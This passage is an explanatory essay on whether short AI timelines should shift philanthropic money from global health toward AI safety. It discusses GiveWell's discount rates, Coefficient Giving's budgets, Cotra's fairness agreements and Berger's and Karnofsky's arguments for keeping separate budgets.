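In the model, the funder chooses the spending plan that does the most good in total over time, after a further discount for other risks. In one example, the best fast interventions do five times as much good as the best slow ones in their first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 shifts more of the money to fast interventions. The funder may also learn a year ahead that AGI is coming, and then spends all the remaining money.

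Cook tentatively concluded that near-termists should spend somewhat sooner, put more into fast interventions, and consider preparing to spend very quickly if they get a warning. One reader suggested keeping people alive until AI could help them, for example with cheaper nets that last only a year, or HIV treatment that is too expensive for a lifetime but worth buying for a year. The model excludes everything that happens after AGI arrives, so it does not include the benefit of living long enough to receive better medicine.

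Short timelines can greatly reduce the value of deworming pills, because much of their estimated benefit is higher income decades after treatment. In 2022, GiveWell discounted later benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some major change would prevent the expected benefits. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040 implies an annual chance of about 3.8%. Raising the total discount rate to 7% to reflect this would cut the value of deworming by 45–46%. A survey of 738 experts with a median date of 2059 implies an annual chance of 1.9%, and a total rate of 5% would cut the value by 19%.

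In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050. The same method converts that to about 2.8% a year, twice the 1.4 points that GiveWell allowed for all kinds of major change combined. Sanjay Joshi's review for SoGive recommended a smaller adjustment of 0.9 points for catastrophic risks. This brought the total discount rate to 4.8%, which lowers the value of deworming by about 15%. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Rethink Priorities spent less time on this part of the rate because it expected other parts to matter more for its recommendations.

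A single discount rate also suits some benefits better than others. If AI goes well, extra income is worth less because people are already richer, but a saved life may be worth more. One reader of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* therefore suggested discounting the value of saving a life only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. Joshi also thought GiveWell applied the risk of catastrophe inconsistently across outcomes. The treatment of health benefits was one point of disagreement in the three evaluations of Rethink Priorities' review summarised in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026).

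Even for income, the date that matters may be later than AI's arrival. In the online discussion *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health*, one participant argued that rapid growth from AI would make deworming and similar programmes less attractive. Another replied that the important date is when the gains reach poor people in developing countries. The first participant thought the Industrial Revolution had probably lifted more people in those countries out of poverty than any health programme. The second agreed that it had reduced poverty overall, but said this had taken a long time.

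Mousa also describes a scenario in which AI takes over the remote work that poor countries sell abroad and factories move back to rich countries. People in poor countries would then still need the extra income that slow programmes provide, but a programme that had trained them for jobs AI now does would have failed.

### Giving sooner or trying to influence AI

Some donors have concluded that they should give to global health while they still can. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes a biologist who had neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to work on AI safety. This donor reasoned that they would not be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence went badly, and that nobody would need the help very much if it went well.

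Caleb Maresca replied that the outcome could fall between these extremes. AI might replace most human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings, while investments earned high returns. Someone who had saved could then help more people. Cook thought it more likely that money would stop being useful, because humans would lose control, die out or live in a world unlike the present one. Saving makes sense only if people still need help after AI arrives and money can still buy it. It also means not buying nets that could save lives now.

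Jackson Wagner raised a different objection when Cook's model appeared in 2022. He wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to expect world-changing AI very soon and respond by rushing money into fast welfare programmes. He thought such a funder should try to influence AI or prepare for it. Cook answered that global health was worthwhile in its own right. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, guessed that some people who don't work on AI safety doubt that they could achieve much there, and Cook agreed.

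In 2025, Wagner said that he had been thinking of giant funders such as Open Philanthropy, and that individuals who gave to effective health charities were doing something very admirable. He also looked for projects that might both help people soon and improve how the world handles AI. Donors could campaign for faster clinical trials, or for poor countries to get new treatments quickly.

Short timelines can also lead a donor to give faster to AI work. A donor whose post featured on the EA Forum Podcast (2026) planned to give away a larger share of income, believing that transformative AI was coming very quickly and that this was a key time to push for a better outcome. This donor differs from ScienceMon mainly in believing that their money can affect AI. A large foundation has less reason than a biologist to assume its money can't, since it can hire people who know the field. Its near-termist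 staff may still conclude that the next AI grant would save fewer people than bed nets would.

### How global health organisations treat timelines

Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion mainly because of the prospect of much more money for global health. Saving a life would cost more once that money arrived, which is a reason to spend sooner. Advances in AI were a secondary reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health donations. A shorter timeline is therefore also a reason to spend a fixed global health budget faster.

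Some outside readers gave AI a larger role. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* argues that AI wealth and short timelines now determine the budgets for bed nets. Coefficient Giving says much of the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" but does not say which ones, so the claim about AI wealth is an inference. Dalva, who opposed the decision, thought donations to AI, biosecurity and several other areas would have a much higher expected return over ten years than those to global health.

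Spending faster means accepting less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving used to require global health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and will now pay about $100. GiveWell lowered its own threshold in 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, so a grant that barely qualifies does three-quarters as much good per dollar as before. Suppose a donor could make a grant at 6 times the benchmark now or wait a year and make one at 8 times. Leaving aside investment returns, AI alone would justify giving now only if it had at least a 25% chance of making the money useless within the year. Only people with very short timelines would put the chance that high, so Coefficient Giving can reasonably treat AI as a secondary factor.

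GiveWell's best grants would remain worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were much greater. Its average grant in 2025 did about 16 times as much good as its benchmark. If a 50% chance of extinction removed 42% of that good, as in the example of the two-year-old, the grant would still do about 9 times as much good as the benchmark, well above the new threshold.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) does not list AI timelines among its reasons for giving more. It mentions a research team that grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, larger grants, cuts in foreign aid and the prospect of substantial new donations. GiveWell has also started to use AI in its own work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff asked a model to generate 20–30 possible criticisms of a report, check whether the report already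 covered them, and keep the best 15.

A staff member at the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally in the 2022 discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, said that AGI timelines "don't matter" for the daily work of distributing nets. The foundation did follow progress on vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population such as mosquitoes. These may well be more useful to follow than AGI forecasts for a charity that plans campaigns about three years ahead.

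Coefficient Giving is paying outside researchers to study the question. One example of what its call for proposals on global health and transformative AI might fund is research on how global health grantmaking should respond to advances in AI, according to University at Albany's *Co-Efficient Giving*. The call excludes the development of new AI tools for particular health problems, according to Arizona State University. Mousa expects most grants to last two years, which means many projects will finish in late 2028 or later. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers about a year before then.

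## The case for keeping separate budgets

People who defend Open Philanthropy's separate budgets can accept that AI may transform the world soon and may kill many people alive today. They argue that the budgets rest on disagreements that forecasts can't settle, such as how far to trust a long chain of reasoning and how to divide money between worldviews with different priorities. These arguments explain much of what critics call an inconsistency, though several also give near-termists reasons to fund some AI work.

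### Near-termism as a disposition

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described near-termism at Open Philanthropy as more a temperament than a doctrine. She said that near-termist staff care about future people in the common-sense way that most altruistic people do, but don't conclude that a bigger world is a better one. She added that they are uncomfortable giving up every familiar charitable goal because of one philosophical argument.

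Cotra also saw a difference in strategy. Longtermist staff hope to do better than other donors by being better philosophers. They expect that if they choose the right goal, even moderately good work towards it will do a great deal. Near-termist staff try to be "the best utilitarian economists they can be". They look through hundreds of possible causes, such as air pollution in India or migration from low-income to middle-income countries, and estimate how many lives work on each would improve per dollar. She thought they used numbers far more than the longtermists did. Longtermists had often chosen fields with only about ten people in them, and spent most of their effort persuading others that the work was reasonable at all.

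Open Philanthropy was a bet that thoughtful philanthropy on behalf of strangers could work on a large scale, and Cotra did not want that bet to depend on one very specific idea of doing good. If all the money went to a cause whose results nobody could see within a lifetime or trace to whoever produced them, the approach might look like a failure.

Cotra became less willing to stake everything on the far future after following the reasoning further. According to the doomsday argument, people would be very surprised to find themselves among the first in an extremely long history, so they have reason to suspect that history will be short. According to the simulation argument, a vast future civilisation might simulate many worlds like ours, so people today may be living in a simulation. She drew no firm conclusion from either argument, but they made her more sympathetic to colleagues who had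 stopped following the reasoning earlier.

### Which doubts evidence can remove

None of this gives a near-termist a reason to discount deaths in an AI disaster. The argument from present lives doesn't depend on a huge population spread across the stars, as the reasoning that Cotra's colleagues distrusted does. Someone who compares hundreds of causes by cost could add AI safety to the list. If it ranked low, it would be because the danger seemed too small or money seemed to do too little to reduce it, and new evidence can change either judgement.

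In 2014, Holden Karnofsky said that he could see how to do good in Africa but saw no such path for the far future. He later changed his mind. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he attributed more than half of the change to years of further thought, during which he had learned what research might make dangerous AI less likely. He attributed most of the rest to progress in AI. Simple methods that used a great deal of computing power had succeeded at many unrelated tasks, so he could imagine the same methods leading to extremely powerful systems and think concretely about what might go wrong with them.

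Other doubts are harder to remove. In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Berger gave the example of a grant for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown pathogen. A funder can find out whether laboratories use the technology for everyday diagnosis, but not whether this has lowered the chance of extinction, because nobody can observe that chance. Safety research on existing AI systems, which Berger was enthusiastic about, has the same limitation. Researchers can see whether they have fixed a fault in a current model, but the fix does not show how much safer a far more capable system will be.

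A donor who refuses every project whose final effect nobody can measure will never fund AI safety, however short timelines become. Open Philanthropy's near-termists accepted more uncertainty than that. They gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, which hopes to use a gene drive to collapse the population of one mosquito species and may fail completely. Berger said his side was very happy to make risky bets on science and policy alongside proven charities, and he did not expect either kind to come out ahead every time. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot be the reason for leaving out AI. A near-termist can still argue that the funder will know if the gene drive fails, while nobody can measure the final effect of AI safety work.

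### How a fairness agreement works

Even if near-termists never give to AI safety, short timelines could change how much money they have. Cotra discussed a method for dividing money, which she called fairness agreements, that treats each worldview as a person who receives an equal share before anyone knows the relevant facts. The parties can agree in advance to move money later, depending on what they discover.

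In her extreme example, they find that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons pose no serious threat, and that the worst remaining danger is an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. It would seem unfair for the longtermist to keep a full share. Before knowing the facts, the longtermist would probably have agreed to give up money if the world turned out to be this safe, in return for more if it turned out to be dangerous.

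A simplified example shows why a longtermist and a near-termist would both accept such a deal. Suppose each has $500 million, and the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous or safe. Each $100 million the longtermist spends does 10 units of good by longtermist standards in a dangerous world and 1 unit in a safe one. The near-termist saves 20,000 people per $100 million in either world. They agree that the near-termist will give the longtermist $200 million if the world is dangerous, and the longtermist will give the near-termist $300 million if it is safe.

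| | Longtermist's money | Good by longtermist standards | Near-termist's money | People the near-termist saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, dangerous world | $500 million | 50 | $500 million | 100,000 |
| No agreement, safe world | $500 million | 5 | $500 million | 100,000 |
| No agreement, average | $500 million | 27.5 | $500 million | 100,000 |
| Agreement, dangerous world | $700 million | 70 | $300 million | 60,000 |
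| Agreement, safe world | $200 million | 2 | $800 million | 160,000 |
| Agreement, average | $450 million | 36 | $550 million | 110,000 |

On average, the near-termist saves 10% more people. The longtermist does 31% more good despite having less money on average, because the money is available when it matters most. Neither has to decide how many present lives a unit of longtermist good is worth, a comparison Open Philanthropy's leaders could not make.

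If the world turns out to be dangerous, the near-termist saves 40,000 fewer people than they would have without the agreement. But they still spend the remaining $300 million by near-termist standards.

Critics therefore get part of what they want from this method. Cotra said Open Philanthropy could agree that the longtermist side would get more money if AI risk proved either larger or more tractable than it then seemed. Many timelines have become much shorter since that conversation in 2021. If shorter timelines make the danger larger without making money much less useful, a funder that had accepted her proposal should have moved money towards AI, but would have had no reason to abolish the near-termist budget.

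Fairness can also favour global health. Cotra compared the worldviews to business partners or family members, who would help if one of them were in surprisingly great need. Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that global health still felt urgent to her, particularly because major institutions had pulled back from it. Money may now have unusually good uses under both worldviews.

### What counts as a surprise

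To apply a fairness agreement, someone has to decide what the parties would have expected, and Cotra had no fully convincing way to do this. One possibility was to imagine representatives of each worldview bargaining when modern philanthropy began, perhaps in the 1800s. Those representing global poverty might have wanted much of their money around the middle of the twentieth century, when poverty was more extreme than it is today but donors could already help. Those representing animals and existential risk would have wanted theirs roughly now.

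Suppose the parties bargained at the beginning of the universe, before knowing how many people it could hold. A longtermist would give up almost all influence in the smaller possible universes in exchange for the most influence in the largest. The real universe has a great many stars but could have had far more, so the longtermist might be left with almost no influence in it.

Cotra favoured a more modest approach. She would start from what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected around 2010, and add money wherever they were later surprised by how much good they could do. Wiblin objected that it seemed arbitrary to privilege those people's views in that year. The choice of year matters for AI. In 2014 Karnofsky saw no good way to work on it, so almost everything that followed is a surprise against a 2010 baseline. By 2016 he already gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI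 within 20 years, so a baseline set then would justify a smaller transfer.

With these problems in mind, Cotra suggested that about a quarter of the money, a figure she "just threw out" in her notes, should depend on fairness agreements, and that only some of that quarter should depend on speculation about the beginning of time. Suppose the other three-quarters is divided equally among three budgets, for longtermists, human-focused near-termists and animal-focused near-termists, so that each has 25% of the total. Alarming news about AI could then raise the longtermist budget to as much as 50%, if it received all of the last quarter, and near-termists would still have half of the money.

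In 2016, Karnofsky described a bargain among people who do not yet know which of them will become rich. Under it, whoever did might give more to neglected areas. The focus on neglected areas once strongly favoured AI, but it favours AI less now that Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in a year.

Both kinds of bargain divide money between donors who want to fund different things, so they do not address the critics' main argument. If AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than bed nets do, near-termists should fund it for their own reasons, and longtermists do not need to bargain for it.

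### Diminishing returns when both causes save present lives

Cotra doubts that diminishing returns can explain the split between longtermists and near-termists. She reasons that after a donor has spent $100 million on bed nets, the next net may go to a place with little malaria, so deworming or cash may do more good. But a longtermist who runs out of good projects has no similar reason to buy nets, because even a long shot at protecting the far future looks better, and so does saving the money until a better chance comes along. She finds it easier to imagine an animal-focused donor improving farms so much that the next dollar would do more good if spent on people.

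If a donor counts only present lives, AI safety and bed nets become two causes within one worldview, as AI safety and biosecurity are for a longtermist. Neither is then astronomically more valuable than the other, so diminishing returns can justify funding both.

Diminishing returns can justify leaving AI safety to other donors. Suppose that when the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, saving one more person alive today costs $2,750, and that this cost rises in proportion to spending. Suppose also that bed nets save a life for $5,500 however many the donor buys. A donor focused on people alive today would then want annual AI safety spending to reach $2 billion but not exceed it. How much that donor should give to AI safety therefore depends on how much others are already spending.

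| What others spend on AI safety | Cost of saving one more present life | What the near-termist should add |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1,375 | Up to $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $2,750 | Up to $1 billion |
| $2 billion | $5,500 | Nothing |
| $4 billion | $11,000 | Nothing |

In the last two rows, the near-termist and the longtermist may agree completely about how dangerous AI is, yet the near-termist should spend everything on nets. A foundation with both budgets would warn about AI catastrophe while handing out nets, and its near-termist budget would save as many present lives as it could.

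The numbers are invented, but the example shows that near-termist money adds something only if the longtermist side runs short of funds while there are still projects that save present lives for less than nets do. A critic of separate budgets has to establish that this is the case. In 2021 the longtermist side had money to spare. Berger told 80,000 Hours that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". When Patel asked Karnofsky what effective altruists could do with ten times as much money, he said he was not even sure what they would do with the money they already had. A transfer from global health then might just have added to the unspent balance.

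The shortage of projects lasted longer in some fields than in others. In late 2024, a member of the AI governance staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for AI policy groups on the political right, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good opportunities. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, and thought the staff had not met most of the people who could do such work. Coefficient Giving has since found far more to fund. Its AI commitments for 2026 make the shortage a much weaker argument for separate budgets than it was in 2021, although the organisation says staff time is still the main limit.

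### Berger's case for global health

Berger told 80,000 Hours that a donor to global health can "just actually go out and save a ton of lives", learn from the results along the way, and plausibly say at the end that the gift changed what happened. He did not want to talk committed longtermists out of their work, and thought there should be far more of them. He was very sympathetic to the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future, but he doubted that people could predict or influence the far future well enough for that idea to guide all their giving.

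Much of Berger's case rested on feedback about whether grants were working. When campaigns to free hens from cages began to succeed, funders could see it, and the money behind the campaigns grew more than tenfold. If the US prison population had grown after five years of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, the organisation would have had reason to question them. Trials can show that a new kind of bed net works 20% better where mosquitoes have become resistant to the old insecticide. Berger thought these gains might compound, though he did not claim that any one of them was enormous. If a programme improved by 10% a year, it would do 2.6 times as much good per dollar after ten years. That advantage is substantial, but small compared with the disagreements about how much AI safety work achieves.

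He was also less sure than many longtermists that their work would help. Suppose one in every thousand people who start thinking about a vast future decides it would be terrible and should never happen. If destroying that future is a thousand times easier than protecting it, drawing attention to the danger could do more harm than good.

Berger traced most of the disagreement to what Karnofsky called cluster thinking in a 2014 blog post. A sequence thinker multiplies a chain of estimates together and acts on the result. A cluster thinker uses several rough methods and rules of thumb, and limits the weight of any single argument, however powerful it would be if right. Berger thought the comparison of hens with people showed the danger of sequence thinking, which tends to give hens either all of the money or none.

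Critics can also use Berger's preference for few worldviews. He thought a funder that diversifies at every opportunity ends up copying the world's variety and has no perspective of its own. His test case was policies to speed up economic growth. His colleagues' estimates suggested that work on such policies could compete with GiveWell's top charities without necessarily beating them, so staff could compare the two directly. If growth had looked a million times better than saving a life, he might have considered giving it a separate share, perhaps 20%, a figure he said was made up. He thought a funder needed worldview diversification when one consideration threatened to overwhelm all the others, but could do without it when a common unit gave reasonable answers.

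AI safety and malaria nets can be compared by how many people alive today they save, and estimates of AI safety's cost per life saved range from far below that of nets to about twice as much. Nowhere in that range does one option outweigh the other by a factor of a million. By Berger's reasoning, near-termist staff should therefore be able to compare an AI grant with a health grant and fund whichever saves more people. The value of future generations would still outweigh everything else, so grants made for their sake would still need a separate budget.

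Berger also listed practical benefits of funding global health work. One grantee had founded a group that campaigned for compensating kidney donors. During the pandemic he used Open Philanthropy's support to start 1Day Sooner, which promoted vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Berger also expected an organisation split evenly between longtermism and global health to attract more staff and donors than one that worked only on AI. Wiblin was uneasy about giving to health for such reasons, and Berger agreed that it would be wrong if the people giving the money thought it was wasted. These benefits give a funder a reason to do some global health work but little guidance on how much, and they do not rule out AI grants from the same budget.

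### Karnofsky on refusing to go all in

Karnofsky defended separate budgets from the longtermist side. In October 2021 he told Ezra Klein that Open Philanthropy was "never going to be an organization that is exclusively long-termist" (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021). He said staff worked with two levels of uncertainty. At the first, they put probabilities on doubtful claims and took unlikely ones seriously if enough was at stake. At the second, they refused to follow this method if it implied putting everything into one cause, and kept several budgets with different philosophies.

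He wanted the organisation to take any chance to do enormous good according to a plausible ethical view. A funder could become the world's largest in farm animal welfare by spending something like 10% of its budget there, and he didn't think it should pass that up just because the ethical view behind it might be wrong.

A donor can refuse to go all in on one cause and still divide the money unequally. Klein quoted a 2018 update in which Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that longtermist causes together receive at least 50% of all available capital. A large shift towards AI would be compatible with everything Karnofsky said.

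In the same conversation he weakened a common objection to AI work. He called lack of knowledge the big obstacle to longtermism, since hardly anyone can say which actions will matter in a billion years. But if AI could bring a radically different future this century, he said, "the timescales have collapsed", and the relevant predictions concern the next few decades. Near-termists already plan on that scale when they fund vaccine research or attempts to eradicate malaria.

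Unlike the critics, Karnofsky gave AI priority mainly for the sake of future people. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he described starting with malaria nets and repeatedly asking how to help even more people, which led him to future people, most of whom might live as digital simulations. Someone who gives AI priority for this reason can consistently leave a share of the money to colleagues who do not count future people. Critics answer that the people who sleep under the nets are in danger too, but whether that justifies moving the money for nets depends on costs, which are not part of Karnofsky's argument.

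### What the donors want

The split also reflects the donors' own aims. Tuna told Stanford PACS that within five to ten years she hoped to see diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis close to elimination worldwide. She also hoped her giving would have helped the world handle transformative AI better than it otherwise would have. She did not present either goal as a means to the other. On AI, she had come to trust the colleagues closest to the work, and she thought it important to let the people who understood it best set the direction, even when it felt less intuitive to her.

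The donors' preferences also affect which AI work gets funded. The Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so the team recommended such projects to other donors. Some of the division between causes may therefore reflect what the donors were willing to fund rather than any calculation.

Donors can have two aims without contradicting themselves. But Tuna also told Stanford PACS that the goal was "to do as much good as we can", and a donor who says that has little reason to object when critics ask whether a different split would do more good.

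### Three ways that short timelines could undercut the budgets

Critics who say that short timelines undercut the case for separate budgets could mean that the near-termist budget should fund some AI work, that a larger share of all the money should go to AI, or, more radically, that Coefficient Giving should stop keeping separate budgets. The table shows what would have to be true for each claim to hold.

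| Premise | Fund some AI work from the near-termist budget | Move the shares towards AI | Drop the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may well arrive while most people now alive are still living | Needed | Enough that it looks likelier or nearer than the split assumed | Needed |
| It could kill a large number of them | Needed | Enough that the danger, or what money can do about it, has grown | Needed |
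| Near-termists count those deaths in full | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than global health does | For at least one grant that nobody else would fund | Not needed | For every dollar |
| AI safety also beats farm animal welfare | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Both outlooks would choose the same AI grants | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Their agreement will last as money and evidence change | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

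The modest claim is only that one AI grant would do more for people alive today than the weakest health grant in the budget. This is consistent with both Cotra's description of near-termists and Berger's preference for direct comparison. But it is hard to find good AI grants that longtermists would leave unfunded.

Pandemic funding offers a precedent for separate budgets. Berger told 80,000 Hours that the biosecurity team concentrated on outbreaks ten or a hundred times worse than COVID-19. He thought it would be rational for longtermists to focus even more on such extreme outbreaks once other funders became interested in ordinary pandemics. He would not have been surprised if his own science team had spent more on preparedness around COVID-19 than the biosecurity team had. Coefficient Giving could divide its AI work in a similar way. A near-termist might pay for defences against AI-assisted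 attacks that could kill a million people but not end civilisation, while a longtermist would probably give those defences lower priority.

Changing each budget's share of the money requires less agreement from near-termists. They don't have to accept any particular cost per life, as long as they would have agreed to a transfer before learning how AI would develop. Disagreement about the shares was normal. Cotra guessed that her most longtermist colleague would give at most about twice as much to longtermism as her least longtermist colleague. Open Philanthropy moved money towards catastrophic risks after FTX collapsed, though mainly because other funding had disappeared.

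How much further the shares should move depends partly on how large they already are. Wiblin pointed out to Cotra that a worldview with a quarter of the budget might only double its achievements if it got everything, so it stood to lose more from a review than it could gain. In 2026, AI and GiveWell's recommendations each receive somewhat under half of Coefficient Giving's money. Karnofsky once guessed that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much in a cause such as AI. If that pattern holds for smaller increases, doubling the AI budget would add only about 23% to what it achieves, while global health would lose nearly all its funding. His guess is a decade old and may be too pessimistic now that the field can absorb more money, but few people behind a veil of ignorance would accept that trade.

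Dropping separate budgets is justified only if every premise in the table is true. The fourth is especially demanding, because AI safety would have to remain the better use of money until the near-termist budget was spent.

Critics who want to abolish separate budgets because AI timelines are short get no help from the expected-value argument that Open Philanthropy's leaders declined to follow, which would give longtermists all the money because the future is so large. That argument would be almost as strong if transformative AI were a century away, so short timelines give people who already distrusted it little reason to trust it more. These critics therefore have to show that spending on AI risk would do more for present lives than the current uses of the money, including hen welfare.
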